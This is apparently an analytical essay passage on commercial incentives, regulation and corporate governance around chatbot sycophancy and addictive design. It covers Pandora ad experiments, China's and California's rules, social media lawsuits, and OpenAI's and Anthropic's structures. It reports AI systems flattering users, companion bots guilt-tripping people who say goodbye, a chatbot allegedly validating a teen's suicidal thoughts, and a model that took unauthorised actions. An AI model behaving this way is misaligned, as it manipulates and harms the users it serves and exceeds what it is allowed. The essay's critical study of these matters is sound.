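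People who heard more advertisements listened less, and the effect was three times as large after 21 months as a one-month experiment would have suggested. Some also switched to paid subscriptions. Price (2018) reports in *Older listeners are as likely to pay to avoid ads* that older listeners were as likely to start paying as to stop listening.

An underestimate of this size can reverse a business decision. Suppose a company increases advertising by 10 per cent and finds after a month that people use the service 4 per cent less. Its revenue is now 1.1 × 0.96 = 1.056 times what it was, a gain of 5.6 per cent. If use eventually falls three times as much, by 12 per cent, revenue will be 1.1 × 0.88 = 0.968 times what it was, a loss of 3.2 per cent.

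*Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a later Pandora experiment that followed more than seven million users for 18 months. The effect on subscriptions stabilised in less than six months, but the effect on listening took more than a year. A six-month test would therefore be biased in favour of more advertisements, because it would capture nearly all the new subscribers they brought in but only part of the loss in listening.

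OpenAI announced in March, less than seven weeks after it launched advertising, that the advertisements had not affected its measures of users' trust. In August it said these measures remained strong. If ChatGPT's users react as slowly as Pandora's, both announcements came too early to show the full effect. OpenAI also didn't say in these posts what its measures are or how it compares people who see advertisements with people who don't.

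Collis's *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* describes a randomly chosen group of Facebook users who are excluded from the company's experiments and see no advertisements, which lets researchers study effects that build up over years. The study found no significant difference in how much these users and ordinary users valued Facebook. This suggests that ordinary, visible advertisements may do users little harm on average, but it provides little evidence about advertisements disguised as advice.

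### When does protecting users pay?

A company that measures for long enough learns which number of advertisements earns the most, but users may still prefer fewer. In the example above, the 10 per cent increase loses money only if people eventually use the service at least 9.1 per cent less. If they had no alternative and cut their use by only 3 per cent, revenue would rise by a factor of 1.1 × 0.97 = 1.067. A 21-month experiment would then correctly show that more advertisements earn more money. The calculation leaves out any loss of enjoyment among people who keep using the service.

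Long-run profit therefore protects users best when they can recognise bad treatment and respond to it easily. People can already switch from ChatGPT to Claude, but they may lose the history and saved preferences that made ChatGPT useful to them. Someone attached to a companion chatbot may find it much harder to leave. Rules or tools that let people take their conversations with them would make long-run profit a stronger protection, because a company would lose more by annoying them.

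The company also has to measure the right response. Clicks were informative at Google because users had learned from experience which advertisements were worth their time. A thumbs-up given before the user has bought anything is much less informative. The company could ask users again a month after the purchase, or later for a loan, or have independent testers check whether its recommendations were good value.

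Finally, managers must be willing to accept lower revenue now for higher revenue later. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) describes engagement and revenue as "two critical, yet often conflicting objectives" for LinkedIn. The company also ran experiments on how members' behaviour changes over time. Google could wait for users to regain their trust in advertisements. Waiting may be harder for OpenAI, which is preparing to sell shares to the public and has been announcing its advertising revenue as a sign of success.

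### What a subscription changes

When subscriptions rather than ads fund a chatbot, no sponsor pays the company to recommend an expensive flight. A subscriber also pays the same flat fee for ten messages or a thousand, while the company pays for the computing power each message uses, so the most profitable subscriber is someone who rarely uses the chatbot and never cancels.

The company still has a reason to make people feel that they can't do without its chatbot. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and sends 300 messages that cost the company 1 cent each. The company keeps $17 a month, or $170 if the person stays for 10 months. With a warmer, more flattering version, the same person sends 600 messages a month, and the monthly profit falls to $14. The company then makes more in total if they stay for 13 months ($182), but slightly less if they stay for only 12 ($168). The cost of computing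 therefore weakens the incentive to encourage heavy use, but the company can still come out ahead if people stay subscribed for long enough.

Subscriptions are a better remedy for biased recommendations than for flattery or dependence. In theory, flat fees remove the incentive for addictive features, but only if customers foresee the harm and refuse to pay for them. Companion apps sell subscriptions, and OpenAI released its flattering update months before ChatGPT had any advertisements.

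Subscriptions also exclude people who can't afford them. For them, a free chatbot with clearly labelled advertisements may be much better than none. OpenAI's main justification for advertising is that it widens access.

A company that offers both a free version with advertisements and a paid version without them can profit from annoying advertisements even if nobody buys what they promote, because annoyed users may pay to avoid them. At Pandora, extra advertisements drove away some listeners but persuaded others to pay. OpenAI has limited this incentive by letting free users turn advertisements off without paying, but those who do get fewer messages, and OpenAI decides how many.

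## Laws against addictive and manipulative design

Users can pressure a company to change only if they notice a problem and can switch to another product. Otherwise, legislators, regulators and courts may have to step in. Many of the new rules respond to extreme cases, such as the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots, but most of the harm that experiments have measured is much smaller. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people found a flattering chatbot more helpful than the alternatives, yet finished slightly less satisfied with the people in their lives. A good test of a law is whether it would apply to a product like this, which users like even though it harms them slightly.

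These are the main rules in force.

| Rules | Main requirements | Whom they protect | Who enforces them |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's rules on human-like AI | No designing for dependence, a reminder every two hours, easy exit | All users, with extra limits for minors | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies |
| California's SB 243 | Disclosure, suicide protocol, breaks every three hours | Mainly minors | Injured users, by suing |
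| New York's companion law | Disclosure every three hours, suicide protocol | All users | State attorney general |
| EU Digital Services Act | Assess and reduce risks, including risks to mental well-being | Users of very large platforms | European Commission |

### China's ban on designing for dependence

China's rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026, apply to AI services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that customer service, work assistants and educational tools are exempt if they don't involve such interaction. The rules would therefore probably not cover a general chatbot that flattered someone about a business plan, as ChatGPT did in April 2025.

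The Japanese law firm シティユーワ法律事務所 translated the full text of the rules as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Article 8 forbids companies from catering to users so excessively that they induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage users' real relationships. Article 10 forbids them from making dependence or the replacement of social contact a goal of the service.

A slight harm would be hard to catch under either article. Under Article 8, a regulator would have to connect the catering to dependence and to damaged relationships. Ibrahim and colleagues needed hundreds of people in each group of their trial to detect the loss of satisfaction, and an inspector reading one person's conversations would never find it. Article 10 depends on the company's aim. A company that trains its chatbot for high ratings, and creates dependence as a by-product, can truthfully say that dependence was never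 the goal.

A service with a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users must send regulators a safety assessment that includes users' ages and how long they spend on the service. But time spent doesn't show whether people wanted to stay, so regulators would learn more if companies also had to ask users how long they had meant to stay.

The rules also require a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. *New regulations reshaping how people interact with AI companions* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes a 20-year-old student who says the pop-ups stop her losing track of time. She had been spending several hundred yuan a month on a companion app, so she is the kind of user the reminders are for. They would not affect the light use that researchers have studied in trials, which came to minutes a day.

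Article 19 is the most promising rule for small harms. When someone asks to leave, the service must stop promptly, and the company may not obstruct them by continuing the conversation. This could apply to the guilt-inducing and teasing replies to goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found on companion apps. A regulator enforcing Article 19 wouldn't have to prove that staying longer had hurt anyone. It could test each app by saying goodbye many times, as the researchers did. The main doubt is whether typing "goodnight" counts as a request to leave, since the article's examples of such requests are on-screen controls, voice commands and keywords.

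### How Chinese companies responded

The fines are tiny, from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious violations and up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if a violation harms someone's life or health. A much bigger threat is that regulators can order a company to stop offering the service and that app stores must remove apps that break the rules.

Before the rules took effect, ByteDance's Doubao, Alibaba's Qwen and Tencent's Yuanbao closed the features that let people create and talk to their own AI characters. Doubao alone had more than 300 million monthly users, according to The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas*.

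The rules didn't require this, since they allow adults to have virtual partners. In *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report by 冯, the law professor Zhang Linghan explains that the platforms had too many user-made characters to check one by one, so they closed the feature to be safe. ByteDance stayed in the business, though. The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* reports that Doubao's notice directed users to a separate companion app. That app, Maoxiang, now checks users' identity and age, according to Superinteressante's *49 mil contas deletadas*.

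Enforcement seems to have focused so far on sexual content and weak age checks rather than on flattery. Regulators in Shanghai removed 14,000 AI characters, but after 15 July 冯 still found an app offering sexualised characters, one of them a 16-year-old girl. Global Times reports that some minors have got round the safeguards. None of this shows whether companion apps now flatter their users less, or whether those users are better off.

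### What California left out

California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), has applied since January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity are exempt, but a general chatbot that people also confide in could well be covered.

A company must disclose that its chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human. It must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users at risk to crisis services. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is AI, suggest a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. From July 2027, companies must report each year how often they refer users to crisis services.

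The original, more ambitious bill would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, or encouraging people to use them more. Companies would also have had to submit to independent audits and publish a summary of the results, according to the California State Assembly. A California Legislature analysis describes an early version as a bill to "prohibit reward systems that foster addictive engagement". An industry coalition led by the trade group TechNet opposed it, and paediatricians and Common Sense Media supported it.

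By 3 July 2025, the bill called for "reasonable steps" against engagement-maximizing strategies that emotionally manipulate users, according to another California Legislature analysis. The final law does not limit rewards or engagement, and it does not require audits.

The remaining rules would do little about a chatbot that adults enjoy but that harms them slightly. Replika's users already know that they are talking to software, and in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, knowing that a reply came from software didn't weaken the influence of its flattery. A clingy reply to an adult's goodbye also doesn't violate the law.

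Yet California's remedy would suit small harms well, because anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus reasonable lawyers' fees. If 31 users each won $1,000, the company would owe more than the largest fine in China's rules. But California's law imposes no duty that covers small harms, while China's rules impose one and back it with only a weak fine.

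The dropped clause's wording on unpredictable rewards would have been hard to apply, because a chatbot answers differently each time and any unexpected compliment is arguably such a reward. But a court could have applied the part about encouraging more use to a chatbot that begged people not to leave.

New York's law on companion chatbots has been in force since November 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* lists it with California's among the first few such laws enacted. Companies must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must remind all users, including adults, at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a human. The state attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations. Like California's law, New York's does not restrict chatbots from flattering users or urging them to keep talking.

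### Europe's case against TikTok

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their design creates and to reduce them. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover for a violation.

The Commission first used the law against addictive design in 2024. TikTok Lite, a version of the app available in France and Spain, let people earn points by watching videos and exchange the points for rewards such as gift cards. The Commission opened a case, and within four months TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU. This is one of the few times a regulator has got a company to remove a feature that users presumably liked, and the Commission acted without waiting for proof of serious harm.

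In February 2026 the Commission issued a preliminary finding that TikTok had failed to assess properly how its main app's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations might harm users. It said the company had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how much time minors spent on the app at night, and that its screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. It suggested changing the app's basic design, for example by phasing out infinite scroll and adding effective breaks. TikTok rejected the findings and has a right to respond before the Commission makes a final decision.

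This approach comes closer to passing the test than a lawsuit by one injured person, because the Commission can consider a design's effects on millions of people. But the Act refers to "serious negative consequences" for physical and mental well-being, and a small average loss of sleep or concentration may not qualify. The Commission has more freedom to protect children, because the same passage covers any negative effects on the protection of minors. The Act also suits companion chatbots poorly, because it was written for services that carry content from other people. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative AI techniques, but only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

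The planned Digital Fairness Act could close part of the gap. The Commission wants it to deal with addictive design and manipulative interfaces across consumer products, and scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so the Act imposes no duties on companies at the end of 2026.

### The social media trials

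In the United States, lawsuits have moved faster than legislation. Thousands of individuals, school districts and governments have sued social media companies over features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. The lawsuits focus on design because Section 230, a federal law, largely protects platforms from liability for what users post.

In March 2026, in the first of these cases to reach a jury in Los Angeles, jurors found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. In June a judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta then appealed (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

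Later cases have mostly ended before trial. In a case due for trial in August, the plaintiff settled with Snap, TikTok and YouTube, then dropped the claims against Meta. In the next Los Angeles case, brought by two teenagers, TikTok, YouTube and Meta settled. That left Snap as the only defendant expected to face trial, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (31 October 2026). Because these are test cases, each result affects what the companies may offer other plaintiffs, but a settlement does not establish whether the design was to blame.

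The states have obtained much more. A New Mexico case over harm to children led to penalties of $942 million against Meta. On 26 August, several days into another trial, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general. The settlement amount was $17.1 billion according to Kanefield, Kron and Craghan's *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance* (2026), and more than $18 billion according to The Straits Times' *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media’s harms* (2026). Meta also agreed to change Instagram and Facebook for teenagers.

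Part of this settlement depended on YouTube and TikTok making similar changes, such as limiting daily screen time. That condition makes sense if Meta feared that teenagers would move to its rivals. In one version of Ichihashi and Kim's model, the platforms themselves benefit from a joint limit. Unlike a verdict against one company, a settlement that covers several could impose that kind of limit.

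Individual lawsuits work badly for slight harms. Allcott and colleagues' estimates imply that self-control problems with apps cost the average user about $80 a year. The Los Angeles jury awarded one woman as much as 75,000 such users lose in a year. No lawyer would take a case over $80, and a plaintiff would struggle to prove that the app had caused the loss. States can sue over many small harms at once. American users together lose about $19 billion a year by the same estimates, roughly the size of Meta's settlement. But the states were suing over injuries to teenagers, which look more serious to a court than the time adults waste.

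### Suits over deaths

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI for wrongful death in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its characters, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed. Character.AI and its backer Google eventually settled the suits against them, as Mondaq's *当AI成为“陪伴者”*, a Chinese guide for companies, recounts, so no jury has decided whether the chatbot was defective. Character.AI had already announced in October 2025 that it would stop offering open-ended chats to under-18s.

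The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that GPT-4o validated their son's suicidal thoughts and that OpenAI designed it to foster dependence. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. Other families sued later, and in July 2026 The Decoder described lawsuits against OpenAI over emotional dependency as ongoing.

These suits could affect ordinary users indirectly. Plaintiffs trying to show that a design was unreasonable can demand internal documents about how the company chose it. If OpenAI had to defend launching an update that its own specialists distrusted, it might be slower to overrule them next time. But the cheapest response to such suits is to detect users in crisis and treat them differently, which could save lives while leaving the product unchanged for everyone else.

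### A duty of loyalty

Some legal scholars want a broader obligation. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the Yale law professor Jack Balkin compares online companies with doctors and lawyers, who learn sensitive things about clients who can't easily check their work. The law treats these professionals as fiduciaries, who must act in their clients' interests rather than exploit their trust. Balkin argues that companies holding large amounts of personal data should have similar duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. A chatbot that gives personal advice fits the comparison even better than the social networks he had in mind.

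In principle, a duty of loyalty would pass the test. Courts ask whose interests a traditional fiduciary served, and can make the fiduciary hand over its profits from a betrayal even if the client lost nothing. If a company released a version of its chatbot because people came back more often, knowing that it left them slightly worse off, that would look disloyal however much they enjoyed it.

Balkin's own version is milder. He would let online companies keep making money from personal data and advertising as long as they don't manipulate users or betray their trust, and he doesn't think they owe users everything a doctor owes a patient. A court applying it might well allow a warm chatbot that people say they like.

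In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen doubt that the duty could work. Most large American technology companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors already owe loyalty to the corporation and its shareholders. If a company makes money by keeping people online, what is best for users will often be bad for shareholders, and its directors can't be loyal to both. Khan and Pozen think this conflict is far deeper than the one doctors face in earning a living from their patients, because the company's whole business depends on exploiting users' attention. They also worry that legislators, reassured by the word "fiduciary", would neglect stronger measures, such as breaking up dominant companies or restricting targeted advertising.

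Balkin replied in 2020 that directors must pursue profit within the law. If the law required loyalty to users, shareholders could not demand that a company break it, just as they cannot demand that it pollute a river. This seems to answer the strictly legal objection well, but not the practical one, because directors choose what the company measures. A company that never asks users how they feel a month later will rarely have evidence of its own disloyalty, so Balkin's duty would need to include an obligation to look for it.

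Senator Brian Schatz first introduced a version of the idea in 2018 in a bill called the Data Care Act, but Congress has not passed it.

### Free speech

Companies can argue that a chatbot's replies and a platform's choice of posts are speech, and that a law against flattery or addictive feeds is therefore censorship. American courts have only partly settled the question. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court reasoned that platforms express themselves when they select posts according to their own standards. But it did not address feeds that respond only to how users behave, which fits a feed ranked purely by engagement. In Garcia's case, the judge wasn't prepared to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's output was speech.

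Balkin meant his proposal partly as an answer to this objection. A lawyer who gives a client self-serving advice can't escape liability by calling it free speech, because the state may regulate what professionals tell people who depend on them. Rules about autoplay or leaving a conversation are even easier to defend, since they restrict what a product does rather than the opinions it conveys.

The objection is much stronger against China's rules. Article 8 also bans AI companions from generating content that violates "socialist core values" or promotes "historical nihilism", a term the authorities use for unwelcome accounts of the past. Companies must monitor users' emotional state and contact a guardian or emergency contact if someone's life appears to be in danger. A government could use such powers to learn what people confide to their AI companions. This is a reason to separate rules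 about manipulation from rules about content, which China's government chose to combine.

### Adult choice

According to 辛 (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, American rules treat users as rational individuals who may decide how close to get to a machine and must accept the consequences, so the law intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide. Chinese rules, in the same account, treat users as vulnerable, and the state actively helps shape users' relationships with AI.

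China's approach harmed some adults. 中国新闻周刊's *“擦边”，一夜终结* (2026), a magazine report, describes a woman whose boyfriend had died in a car crash in June. She built an AI character with his voice and their shared memories to help her through her grief. Four days after she finished it, Doubao announced that it would close the feature. She felt she had lost him again. Perhaps the character would have kept her from recovering, but neither she nor the regulator could know that.

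Not every rule overrides adults in this way. Article 19 enforces a choice that a person has already made by saying goodbye. Other rules let people make choices they can't make alone. The students whom Bursztyn and colleagues found trapped on TikTok needed a common rule to leave it together. Neither argument justifies stopping an adult from having a fawning companion that they want on reflection as well as in the moment, so the case for a ban there rests on someone else's view of a good life.

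### Vague definitions

Zhang told 冯 that the hardest part of China's rules is knowing when they apply, because there is no numerical threshold for "inducing addiction" or for an emotional state that requires intervention. 董 and 汪 (2026) also criticise the rules' definitions in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*. They object to identifying vulnerable people by age alone and would also consider mental health, though that would require companies to learn even more about their users.

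Vague rules can lead a cautious company to remove things that the law allows, as Doubao seems to have done, and can let a bolder one carry on by arguing that nobody can prove dependence. Defenders of such rules can point out that courts have applied broad words like "reasonable" and "negligent" for centuries, giving them meaning case by case. But this takes years, and a chatbot may change every few weeks.

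Legislators can avoid some of the vagueness by banning particular practices, as Article 19 does. But training can produce a new way of keeping people talking before anyone has thought to prohibit it. A law could also require large companies to test how each new version affects users. They would keep a small, randomly chosen group of consenting users on the old version, ask both groups some weeks later about their sleep, their relationships and whether they were glad of the time they had spent, and give the results to a regulator. Such a law wouldn't need a definition of addiction, and with enough users the comparison could reveal a harm too small for any one user to notice. The regulator would still have to decide how much harm justifies taking away something that people enjoy.

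## Ownership, funding and published rules as checks

Regulators usually act after a company has chosen what to sell. Changing whom the company answers to, or where its money comes from, might change that choice. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried this. Each is a public benefit corporation, and a separate body picks most or all of its directors.

### What an ordinary company may do for its users

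People often assume that American law obliges a company to make as much money as it can, and they tend to cite a Delaware case about Craigslist, the classified advertising site. The judge's opinion, *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark* (Chandler, 2010), describes a business with about 34 employees that published nearly all its listings free, charging only for job advertisements in certain cities and apartment listings in New York. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster owned most of the shares. In 2004 eBay bought the remaining 28.4 per cent from a shareholder who had been pressing them to earn more from the site.

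In 2007 eBay launched a competing site and refused to sell its stake. Newmark and Buckmaster responded as directors with three measures:

- A "poison pill" restricted eBay from buying more shares and made it hard to sell its stake as one block.
- Staggered elections meant that eBay could no longer be sure of choosing one of the three directors.
- Craigslist offered new shares to any shareholder who gave it first refusal on their existing ones. The two men accepted and eBay didn't, so its stake fell to 24.9 per cent.

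The court cancelled the first and third measures and let the second stand. Newmark and Buckmaster had defended the poison pill as a way to protect Craigslist's public-service culture from what eBay might do after they died. Chandler found that they hadn't proved that such a culture existed or that it benefited shareholders, and that they had acted to punish eBay. He also ruled that directors of a for-profit corporation can't use a poison pill to defend a policy that openly rejects making money for shareholders, at least when another shareholder objects.

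The legal duty to shareholders is narrower than the popular version of it. The court didn't order Craigslist to charge for more listings, and Chandler noted that the two men could keep the site as it was while they held a majority. For everyday decisions, courts apply the business judgment rule, under which they presume that directors acted in good faith and on good information, and don't interfere if the decision had any rational business purpose. Directors can pay higher wages or give to charity if they can rationally connect the spending to eventual value for shareholders.

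The directors of an ordinary AI company could therefore justify rejecting a flattering model that raised retention by arguing that it would lose users' trust later. A court would easily uphold Google's decision to halve its mobile advertisements. Directors would face legal trouble only if they announced that they preferred the honest model even though it would always earn less, and someone then sued. The law is stricter when a company sells control of itself, because directors must then seek the best price. Day to day, competitors and investors put much more pressure on companies to please users than courts do.

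### What a public benefit corporation adds

Directors of a public benefit corporation may do what Newmark and Buckmaster wanted to do. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, they must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its founding document. A chatbot's users are clearly among the people the company materially affects.

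But the same law says that directors owe no duty to those people. Only shareholders can sue over how directors strike the balance, and they need at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, a 2 per cent stake was worth about $10 billion. At Anthropic's closing price on its first day of trading in November 2026, $2 million bought about 20,600 shares. Shareholders can combine their holdings, so 2,000 Claude users with $1,000 of shares each could bring a case. But they would be suing as investors, and someone harmed by the chatbot who owned no shares could not join them.

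They would also probably lose. A director satisfies the duty if the decision was informed, free of personal interest and one that a sensible person could approve. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) describes a case involving MPower Financing, a student lender. Short of cash, the company accepted a deal that let two existing lenders raise their stake from about 25 per cent to nearly 85 per cent. Other shareholders complained that the directors had not looked hard enough for a better price. In July 2026 the court dismissed the claim, holding that directors of a public benefit corporation need not pursue the highest price to the exclusion of everything else, even in a sale of control.

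The ruling protects directors who want to put users first, but also those who consider users' interests only briefly before choosing growth. The law requires the company to report to shareholders at least every two years, giving the standards its board has set and facts about whether it has met them. But the board doesn't have to include users' sleep or friendships in those standards, and the company doesn't have to make the report public.

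### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI has gone further than the law requires. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, a non-profit called the OpenAI Foundation has appointed all the directors of the company that makes ChatGPT since October 2025, and can replace them at any time. The company and the Foundation share the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, set conditions for agreeing not to oppose this arrangement. On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the Foundation can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The California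 Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also commits OpenAI to reducing risks to "teens and others" and publishing a report on its mission at least once a year.

Much depends on what counts as a safety issue. A model that encourages suicide surely raises one. A model that leaves people slightly less satisfied with their friends might look like a matter of tone, as flattery did to some of OpenAI's testers in April 2025. The memorandum doesn't specify whether such a model raises a safety issue. If the directors treat it as a product decision, they can weigh users' interests against revenue, like those of any other public benefit corporation. If the Foundation's committee takes it up, revenue isn't supposed to be considered at all. The committee could settle much of this by declaring sycophancy and dependence safety issues.

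*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by the coalition Not For Private Gain, describes several weaknesses in the OpenAI Foundation's oversight of the company. All but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, although OpenAI had agreed that one more would leave that board within a year. A director who serves on both has to supervise their own decisions. Shareholders can also remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The Foundation held 26 per cent of the company at the time of the restructuring, and will receive more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The coalition fears that this financial interest could make the Foundation favour speed over caution. The Foundation's stake also pays for its charitable work, so a director could sincerely see growth as a way to do good.

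### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they worried it wasn't developing AI safely, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The company's stated public benefit is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" (quoted in Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026).

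The five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial interest in the company, which avoids the Foundation's conflict over money. The Trust elects four of the seven directors. However, the founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If fewer than three founders remain, their special share eventually disappears and the Trust becomes much more powerful.

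Users therefore depend on the founders' intentions, much as Craigslist's users depended on Newmark and Buckmaster. Anthropic's founders have a better legal position, since a public benefit corporation can openly accept lower profits, but they also have far larger bills. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports commitments of about $895 billion, mostly for computing, of which $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, so a year at that rate would not quite cover the next year's commitments. Anthropic has plenty of cash, but it has committed to buying more computing power than it could use without becoming a much bigger business.

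Where that business comes from may matter more to users than who elects the board. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* attributes much of Anthropic's growth to Claude Code, a tool for programmers. Programmers soon find out whether code runs, so flattering them does little to keep their business. A company that gets most of its revenue from such customers can risk being less agreeable to someone who is lonely or planning to leave their job. That protection would weaken if Anthropic came to rely on consumers for its growth.

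### Have these bodies put users first?

No documented decision has come to light in which OpenAI's Foundation, its safety committee or Anthropic's Trust put users' welfare ahead of growth. They may have done so in private, since a committee can send a model back for more work without the public knowing.

When OpenAI restructured, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. He overlooked, or perhaps didn't count, an attempt in November 2023, when the non-profit's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The board's complaint wasn't about users' welfare, but the episode showed that a legal right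 to dismiss people gives a board little control if staff and investors won't accept its use.

OpenAI gave up some growth in September 2026, when it held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model. The company's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). The concern was that the model took unauthorised actions, not that it pleased people too much, and Beaumont mentions no role for the Foundation. Anthropic's refusal to carry advertisements is more relevant here, but it came from the company rather than the Trust, and it also helps sell Claude.

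In September 2025, while the attorneys general of California and Delaware were still reviewing OpenAI's restructuring, they told the company that recent deaths among young users were "unacceptable" and that its charitable mission required safe deployment, according to MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025). OpenAI was then preparing parental controls and software to predict users' ages. Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, noted that his review gave the company a reason beyond safety to make changes. OpenAI was also facing a lawsuit over Adam Raine's death, so it is hard to tell how much influence Bonta had. The two attorneys general have less leverage now that the restructuring is complete, though they can still enforce its conditions.

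The most telling evidence is OpenAI's release of a flattering update in April 2025. OpenAI was still under its old structure, in which the non-profit had more direct control than it has now and the mission officially outranked profit in every decision. But the update had a good A/B test result and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, so managers could launch it without defying the mission or having to consult the board.

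### Published rules and how companies test them

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish documents describing how their models should behave. By April 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec already told models not to be sycophantic. It said that the facts in an answer shouldn't depend on how the user phrases a question, and that a model reviewing someone's work should be a firm sounding board rather than a source of praise. Later that year, one revision said the model must not pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself, and another added a section on respecting users' "real-world ties", which discourages replies that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the chatbot.

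Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, tells Claude to avoid sycophancy and not to encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in a person's real interest. Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friendship is good for them, not out of compulsion. The constitution accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. Claude can also give emotional support to someone who relies on it for that, but it should care whether they have other support.

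This is the reflective preference standard. It is hard for a chatbot to apply because the chatbot receives only what a user types and can't observe how their week went. Users may also endorse flattery that they mistake for impartial advice.

The rules already existed when OpenAI launched its sycophantic model, so it matters whether anyone checks that a model follows them before its release. Both companies now do. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5 per cent to below 6 per cent on a test designed to provoke them. That October it said an updated GPT-5 followed its rules on emotional reliance in 97 per cent of difficult conversations, compared with 50 per cent for the previous version. Another AI model graded the replies, and OpenAI chose the conversations and defined what counted as a good reply.

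Anthropic published a less flattering result in December 2025. It gave its newest models old conversations that had already gone wrong and asked them to continue. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected course only 10 per cent of the time and the smaller Haiku 4.5 37 per cent, a weakness that a test of single replies would not have revealed. Anthropic suggested that the results partly reflected a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy.

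These tests make a repeat of April 2025 less likely, at least in such a crude form. But they measure the model's words, so a model could pass every one and still leave its users lonelier after a year. The documents are also mainly instructions to a model, and they don't stop managers from choosing between two compliant versions by how many users return. OpenAI could partly address this in the annual public report California requires, by stating which measures it used to decide on launches and what happened to users afterwards.

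### Broadcasters that need not follow their audience

A company with an ideal board still needs customers. Public-service broadcasters have tried to remove that need. John Reith, who ran the BBC from 1922 to 1938, could do this because listeners paid for a licence to own a radio, whatever they listened to. He wanted the BBC to inform and educate as well as entertain. In *Broadcast over Britain* (1924), he answered the charge that the BBC gave people what it thought they needed instead of what they wanted by writing that "few know what they want, and very few what they need".

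The paternalism objection applies especially clearly to the BBC under Reith. The BBC's funding let it ignore what its audience wanted, but didn't stop people from switching to other stations. In the 1930s Reith filled Sundays with religion and serious programmes, and many people listened instead to dance music from commercial stations on the Continent, such as Radio Luxembourg. When commercial television arrived in 1955, it soon took most of the audience in homes that could receive both services. The BBC won much of that audience back over the following decade, largely by making more popular programmes.

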